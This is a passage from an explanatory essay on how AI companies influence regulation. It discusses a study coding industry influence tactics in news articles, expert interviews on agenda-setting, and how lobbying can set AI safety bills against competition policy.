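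None of the 11 arguments is a warning about extinction or loss of control. This is some evidence against the claim that companies use safety talk to escape regulation, especially as about a third of the Reuters articles came from the months around the Bletchley summit. But the method could have missed such warnings, because a researcher looking for excuses to avoid rules might not record an executive's warning that sounds like a request for rules. One of the 27 forms of influence, "ethics washing", does cover companies that present themselves as protecting safety but do little about it.

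The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people also read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they identified no form of influence in common until they discussed their answers. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and don't claim that any tactic changed a law.

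Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence, more than named any other. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals. The first two would hurt both safety and efforts to curb corporate power. The third could hurt either, since one company may want lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and another may want them to focus on current problems, as Nick Clegg did at Meta. The experts follow this process closely, but their judgements don't measure how often industry influence succeeds.

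Lobbying could also make the two concerns compete when they otherwise would not. Suppose a state legislature has time to pass both a testing law for advanced models and a limit on exclusive deals between cloud companies and AI developers. If industry lobbying can block all but one AI bill a year, supporters of the two bills have to compete to get theirs passed. Supporters of the bill that fails could then blame the one that passed, although the legislature had time for both.
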